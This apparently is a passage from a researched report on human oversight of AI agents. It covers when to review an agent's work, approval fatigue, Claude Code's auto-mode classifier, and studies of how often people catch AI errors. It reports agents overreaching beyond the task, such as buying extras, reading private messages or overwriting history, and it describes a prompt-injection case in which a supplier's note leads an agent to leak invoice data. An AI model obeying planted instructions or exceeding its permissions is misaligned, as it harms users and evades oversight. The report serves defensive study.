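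How carefully developers review an agent's code depends on what the code is for. One developer working on a larger system reads and approves every line, while another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

Many reviewers also take shortcuts. Some read the test results instead of the code, which is reasonable if the tests are good. Others treat a good plan as evidence that the agent did good work. They assume that the agent followed the plan, which is what a final review should check.

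The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews are useful evidence of how some early adopters work, but they don't measure how many errors each kind of oversight catches.

### What only the finished work shows

An agent can execute a sound plan badly. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to arrange a trip to Japan. Its plan was correct, but it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of the results were right when nobody supervised the execution, compared with 22% to 23% when people could check and correct each action. Reviewing the plan couldn't have caught this error, because the agent made it during execution.

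Some faults also appear only when the parts come together. In the MarkovSim runs, eight faults passed the checks on their own steps and entered the model that later steps built on. Two of them came from steps that were each correct but conflicted with each other. For example, two steps in one run used different units, and the mismatch was found only when the agent extracted the final result. The research firm would have the same problem if one table gave revenue in millions of dollars and another in thousands.

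The units example also shows the danger of waiting. The agent found the mismatch only after building nearly the whole model on it, and its attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without a result. A check that compared units across steps could have caught the mismatch sooner.

Early reviewers can also waste time on errors that would never have reached the client, while a final reviewer deals only with the errors that remain. *The Hallucination Snowball* counted 26.6% of the seeded errors as corrected even in the pipeline without checks, in addition to the figures that disappeared.

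Finally, a fresh reviewer has no earlier approvals to defend. An analyst who has already approved the plan and the table may expect the report to be right and read it less carefully. GitLab's "lighter confirmation" encourages that expectation. This argument is plausible, but a fresh reviewer can still miss things. Lei and colleagues started a new copy of their AI engineer at every checkpoint, and a new copy still approved a stress value that had the right magnitude but the wrong sign.

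### Early, late and combined review

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared early and late intervention directly in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system turns a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. They ran it on ten machine learning topics with different schedules of expert guidance. Early guidance covered the choice of literature, the hypotheses and the design of the experiment. Late guidance covered the analysis of the results, the draft and the final quality check. They counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

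| Guidance | Points with guidance | Valid papers, out of 10 topics | Accepted papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Early only | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Late only | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Two early points and one late | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Three early points and three late | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 |

The reported acceptance rates of 37.5% for early guidance and 50% for late guidance count only the valid papers. Across all ten topics, each schedule produced three accepted papers.

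Early and late guidance fixed different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to a manageable 60. Late guidance made the paper's claims match its measurements, but it couldn't supply measurements the experiment hadn't produced. Combining the two worked best. Even with guidance at only three points, mixing early and late points did better than putting all three at the same end. Guidance at every stage did worse than guidance at six well-chosen points, perhaps because most of it was simple approval.

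These differences are small, and luck could explain some of them. The late-only runs produced two fewer valid papers than the runs without guidance, even though neither had any help until the results were in. The guidance was also scripted, so the experiment shows what good advice can do at each point, not whether a live reviewer would think of it.

### When each is the better choice

An early check is better when the next step will hide the evidence and the reviewer has something to compare the work with, as with the research firm's extracted table. It is also better when the next step is expensive to repeat or impossible to undo. Reviewing a plan is most useful when the reviewer knows something about the goal that the AI would have to guess, but the reviewer can learn little from a plan about whether the AI will carry it out correctly.

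A final check is better than early review when faults show up in the finished work, as when a program fails a good test, and the AI can easily redo the work. The case for a final check is also stronger when the steps are reliable, as the two-step calculation showed. Some form of final check is necessary if parts that are correct on their own can conflict. But it has to happen before any irreversible action, and the reviewer must be able to send the work back.

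The research firm can also make its final check faster. A final check with the filing at hand took 35 minutes per report and nearly broke even. Suppose the AI linked every figure in the report to the line of the filing it came from, and this cut the review to 25 minutes. The check would then cost $27.60 and still avoid $36.00 of loss. Ignoring the small cost of redrafting, the firm would gain $8.40 per report, more than the $6.20 it gains from checking the table.

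## Approving an agent's actions before they take effect

Even if the research firm's final check finds every wrong figure, the agent can still email the report to the wrong client. An approval prompt before the agent sends the email guards against this. It costs about $0.50 of the analyst's time, against an expected loss of $67.50 per report, which makes it the easiest checkpoint in the workflow to justify. Asking for approval before every action would backfire, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them or switch them off, leaving them unprotected when the agent proposes something that matters.

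### Actions that nobody can take back

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also recommends approval for unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, worked with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK to issue guidance on AI agents. According to the news site CyberScoop, the guidance calls for a person to sign off on high-impact actions and lets the system's designers choose those actions. Leaving this choice to designers is sensible because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge how risky its next action is.

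Whether an action is irreversible can be less obvious than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- Someone has a full record of the earlier state.
- The person undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A report sent to the wrong client fails the third condition, even if the firm deletes the message. A payment usually fails the second, since the firm needs the recipient or a bank to return the money. Deleting a file can meet all three if the firm has a backup.

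Sending and paying also suit an approval prompt because the analyst can judge a recipient or an amount in seconds, whereas most of what an agent does takes longer to judge.

### How too many prompts defeat the purpose

If the firm's agent makes 60 tool calls for each of 200 reports a month, asking the analyst to approve every call would produce 12,000 prompts. At five seconds each, they would take almost 17 of the analyst's 40 hours. Only 200 of the prompts would be about sending an email. The analyst would reach each of those after approving 59 others, and the resulting loss of attention is called approval fatigue.

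Approval prompts often make careful review difficult. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts didn't show what the command would do to the user's files.

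Many users of Claude Code have turned off at least some of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Someone who turns off the prompts to avoid approving file searches also loses the prompt that would appear before the agent deletes a database.

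### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

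But the approval rate alone can't show that people are careless. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 prompts, of which 20 propose something they should refuse:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad actions refused, out of 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Good actions refused, out of 980 | 12 | 27 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |

If only 5 of the 1,000 actions were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, and an approval rate of 97% would mean too many refusals. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent, because a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. That is a reasonable warning sign, but good review also produces a low override rate when errors are rare. IMDA also suggests tracking response time, which helps distinguish rubber-stamping from good review, since someone who approves a long command in one second hasn't read it.

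The 39% figure for plans isn't conclusive either. Users can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but they rarely have an alternative in mind when an agent asks to list the files in a folder.

### The test with 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

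The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

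| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers added little to the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

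Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the test in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers had little reason to protect a codebase that wasn't theirs, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this test, and a classifier can catch more harmful commands by blocking more commands overall. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

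The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do that, sessions with manual approval will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however good the reviewers are.

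### What the classifier gets wrong

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder unchecked, because developers can review them through version control. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the decision.

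In its earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

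The person who gave an instruction knows best what it covered, so it makes sense to ask them about a few important actions. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Its August article still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A wrongly blocked action usually does little harm, because the agent can look for a safer way to do the same thing. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

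### Interrupting instead of approving

In Anthropic's February 2026 data, described earlier, experienced users moved away from manual approval but interrupted the agent more often. Humans also seem to be less involved in complex work. They were involved in some way in 87% of the sampled tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also take on more of the complex tasks.

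The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

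Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer to ask whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence on fatigue supports it. Monitoring works best for software, which developers can test and correct before release. It doesn't work for the research firm's email, because the client may already have the report by the time the analyst interrupts.

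### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

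One group had to allow or refuse every action. A second group had automatic review, in which a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
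|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group alone after the initial random assignment. In the original randomized sample, the gap between the rules and approval of every action was larger, at 25.0 points.

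The rules did little harm by themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked all such attempts without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one.

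Participants with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Part of this difference arises because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, which leaves the more permissive participants in the count. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 20.1-point gap covers every overreach action, whether or not a prompt appeared. People may have felt that their rules were already protecting them, although the study can't show that.

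An action can also overreach without doing harm. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, and many were probably glad of the help. Without the airport call, the two approval rates still differ, at 61% and 32%.

Unlike Anthropic's automatic review, Yan's model could refer an action to a person but could not block it. It referred all seven overreach actions, and participants then approved 46% of them. A good automatic check is much less useful if it can only show someone another prompt.

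### A harmless-looking step in a forbidden sequence

Sometimes a reviewer can't judge an action without knowing the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name looks ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

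The research firm could have the same problem if a report for one client included a paragraph from confidential notes about another client. An analyst who checked only the recipient's address would approve the email.

Hossain and colleagues' solution records which files the agent used to make each new file. The approval screen then shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of the combined consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can check that statement by opening the events behind it.

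Researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each participant made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description (conventional prompt) | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
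| Details, user's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 points from the first screen to the last, while legitimate approvals fell by only 5.9, so people were refusing selectively. Most of the improvement came from showing them the facts. The further gain from organizing those facts around the consequence is uncertain. It was 7.9 points after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on several intermediate steps, the last two screens did equally badly, each with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

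These participants also saw an unsafe request half the time, which probably kept them alert, while the research firm's analyst would see one wrong recipient in about 200 emails. Even so, the better screen costs only about $2.05 more per report than the conventional prompt. It adds 17 seconds ($0.28) and about 6 wrong refusals per 100 reports, which come to $1.77 per report if each refusal wastes $30. If the screen stopped another 31% of wrongly addressed emails, it would avoid about $21 of expected loss per report, and it would still roughly break even with a tenth of that effect.

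The same record of files can also be used to block actions automatically. In a separate test with two small, older models as agents, blocking whatever the monitoring software flagged or couldn't verify cut runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But when part of the record was missing, blocking everything uncertain reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

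Waghmare and Sufi tried a simpler rule, under which an agent that has read any data must get approval before sending anything outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. In a replay of recorded runs, this rule would have required approval for all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval before every change to data. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The rule also wouldn't help in the invoice example if the auditor was on the approved list.

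### Making actions reversible

An action the firm can easily undo needs no approval prompt. The agent can move old files to a trash folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, or save each edit to the table as a new version. These safeguards cost almost nothing and don't depend on anyone watching when the agent acts.

However, undoing an action can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to reverse an agent's edit to a file after someone else had changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but if the edits overlapped, the software left the conflict for someone to resolve. A firm that relies on undo therefore needs to check for later changes before restoring anything.

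Saving copies also may not remove many prompts. In the replay of 1,209 ordinary runs, asking before every hard-to-reverse action produced about 1,900 prompts. Saving copies of private files in advance removed only one, because few of the recorded actions were file changes that a saved copy could cover. A coding agent that mostly edits files should benefit more.

Few agent systems can undo much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, found some way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo external effects such as payments were even rarer.

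For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with the option of undoing the action afterward. A delay may also help when an action can't be undone. The research firm could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, just as it held reports on its website for an hour in the earlier example. The delay is useful only if someone is watching, and ten minutes would give that person time to notice a wrong recipient, though probably not a wrong revenue figure.

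### Which actions should wait for a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the system blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about everything else. This can still leave the person with hundreds of prompts. The firm should first make as many actions as possible reversible, then leave most technical actions to an automatic check that can block them.

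| Action at the research firm | What should happen | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read a filing, calculate growth | Allow | Nothing outside the workflow changes |
| Edit the table or draft | Allow and keep earlier versions | The firm can restore them |
| Delete old files | Move them to a trash folder | The firm can recover them for 30 days |
| Run an unfamiliar script | Check automatically | The analyst can't judge it from one line |
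| Upload client files to a public site | Block | The workflow never needs this |
| Email a report to a client | Wait for a person | The client can't unread it |
| Pay a new supplier | Wait for a person | The firm may not get the money back |

An agent that can edit the table without an approval prompt can still enter wrong figures, so the $358 million needs a handoff check or a final check against the filing.

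Asking a person about the email is still worthwhile, despite the poor results in Anthropic's test. As calculated earlier, the address check is worth the analyst's time even if the analyst catches only one wrong recipient in a hundred, and testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands even late in their sessions. Ordinary code should compare the address with the client's record first, which costs less than half a minute of the analyst's time. The analyst can then concentrate on what the code can't check, such as whether the attachment contains anything this client shouldn't see.

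Payments and emails together might produce a little over 200 prompts a month instead of 12,000. Reviewing them would take about two hours at 33 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues measured for their most informative screen.

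## How often people catch AI errors

The research firm's handoff check pays for itself only if the analyst catches at least 47% of the misread figures, and the firm has assumed 60%. Published catch rates range from about 20% to almost 90%, depending on the reviewer and the material, and several are below 47%.

### Wrong outputs and missing ones

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, can cause two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when the analyst approves the $358 million because the AI put it in the table. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the output left something out.

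Suppose the filing has a note saying that $30 million of this year's revenue came from a one-time contract. Without that contract, revenue would have fallen. If the AI leaves out the note, every figure in the table still matches the filing, so an analyst who checks the table line by line will approve it.

*For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical consultations, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. Most experiments on people test only errors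 of commission, so a good catch rate in one of them is no evidence that a reviewer would notice an omission.

People can also miss errors for reasons other than automation bias. The analyst might overlook $358 million just as easily in a table a colleague had typed. To show that automation bias caused the miss, researchers have to compare people who saw the machine's wrong output with people who did the same task without it, and many experiments lack that comparison.

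The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already had a favorable view of AI. If the firm's analyst can approve a table with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the form will probably lower the catch rate.

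### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless bags tends to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting a weapon.

This makes it risky to apply laboratory results to ordinary work. Researchers can't wait months for a rare error, so they plant many. In the experiments described below, the AI was typically wrong in a quarter to a half of the cases. At the research firm, 3% of the tables contain a misread figure, so an analyst who checks 120 tables a month sees fewer than four bad ones. If the rarity of errors lowered the catch rate from 60% to 45%, the handoff check would avoid only $21.60 of loss per report and still cost $22.60.

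Some of the decline may be a reasonable use of time, since each minute of checking finds fewer errors when there are fewer to find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this idea on an AI reviewer that checked drafts giving three figures for each of three companies. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it looked up more figures as errors became more common. It caught 32% of the seeded errors with one lookup per draft, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. No people took part, so this isn't evidence of a low-prevalence effect in human reviewers. But an analyst who has stopped expecting errors and looks up three figures instead of nine would probably miss many more errors in the same way.

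### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people review an agent's finished work. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, with an average age of 25, and most rated themselves intermediate Python programmers. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent.

In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, the code failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

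Of the 72 silent-defect tasks, 71 had usable results. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). In 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a fix. In the first three tasks, for example, it averaged 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones. Asking the firm's analyst how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to find the tables that need a second look.

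Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer average includes time spent fixing the defect and testing the result, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness also gave some indication of whether they had caught a defect, but only when compared with their usual ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

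### Where the reviews broke down

Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge could reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

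Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---:|
| Some check beyond the required automatic ones | 65 |
| A check aimed at the task's own requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The catch rate rises from 39% to between 42% and 45% if it includes defects that participants recognized but failed to repair.

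The largest loss came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. Rereading a client report to see whether it makes sense is also a generic check, whereas checking the revenue line in the filing exposes the error. In another five tasks, participants produced the evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

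After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, more of their checks dealt with the actual requirements and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain some of the gain. The 28% is probably the better guide to ordinary work, where nobody has just shown the reviewer a list of missed errors.

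Even an obvious failure seems to keep people alert only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the difference as suggestive. If it holds up, a single success may be enough to make a reviewer relax, which would be a problem for an analyst who usually sees dozens of correct tables in a row.

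More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so a different set of six tasks could easily have produced a figure of 25% or 55%. The stakes were also low, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Professionals reviewing their own company's code may be more careful, but they also have much more code to read. The design is still useful for deciding where to place human review, because every silent defect had already passed the automatic checks, so the study measures what people add after those checks.

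### Physicians who consulted ChatGPT

The most direct medical evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

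| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 |
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also received three sound ones. If that group did as well as the first on those three cases, it reached the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). This isn't quite the rate at which people caught errors, because some never saw the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

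The comparison group received correct recommendations rather than none, so the trial can't separate the harm done by the errors from the help that correct recommendations gave. An older trial suggests that this help may have been small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and cases.

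In that older trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it, but physicians with access to the model scored almost no higher than those without it. They may have rejected its good answers or never asked it the right questions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more accurate, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

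The people who benefit most from AI may also be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased.

Training alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, since everyone in the Pakistani trial had received it. Warning cues may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that they produced a gain of 7.6 points among 72 physicians.

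### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Unlike the diagnostic trials, image-reading research measures both missed errors and false rejections. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on the standard BI-RADS scale. Next to each image, they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

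| Radiologist's experience | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate. The middle column implies a false rejection rate of 18% to 20%, the share of cases in which radiologists departed from a correct AI rating. Very experienced radiologists rejected good suggestions about as often as beginners did but overcame more than twice as many bad ones, so they were better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious of the AI.

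Radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the later cases, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept from a real product. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, meaning that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, radiologists might miss an even larger share of a better AI's errors.

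### Reviews that caught most errors

Human review can work very well. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

This task was probably easier than the others because errors were common, which gave reviewers reason to expect them, and because a clinician who was at the consultation remembers what people said and can notice a wrong word without looking anything up. The firm's analyst has a similar advantage at the handoff check, with the filing open next to the table, but errors there are less frequent.

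The same review cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. For some kinds of work, editing can take more time than the AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing an AI draft than writing the reply themselves.

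Errors in AI-drafted replies to patients can be serious. When Mass General Brigham tested replies written by GPT-4, a 2023 model, 58% were acceptable without editing and 7% were unsafe if left unedited (*Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*).

Hospital records provide less evidence of whether clinicians catch unsafe AI-drafted replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzes the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply, so an unused draft wasn't necessarily one that a clinician had reviewed and rejected. The logs also don't record which drafts were wrong, so the health system, like the research firm, can't calculate a catch rate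 from its records.

### Cadets, food benefits and an invented precedent

Evidence about public officials is thinner. The closest recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the general public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, received advice that sometimes contradicted it, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI. The rate was 9.0% for the public (143 cases) and 3.9% for the cadets (20 cases).

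This doesn't mean the cadets caught 96% of the errors, because the measure leaves out anyone whose first answer was wrong and who then received wrong advice that agreed with it. People who have committed to an answer may also be less willing to drop it, whereas the firm's analyst sees the AI's table first and has no earlier answer to defend. The difference between the groups is large enough to be convincing, but it could come from the cadets' training, their motivation or the kind of people West Point admits.

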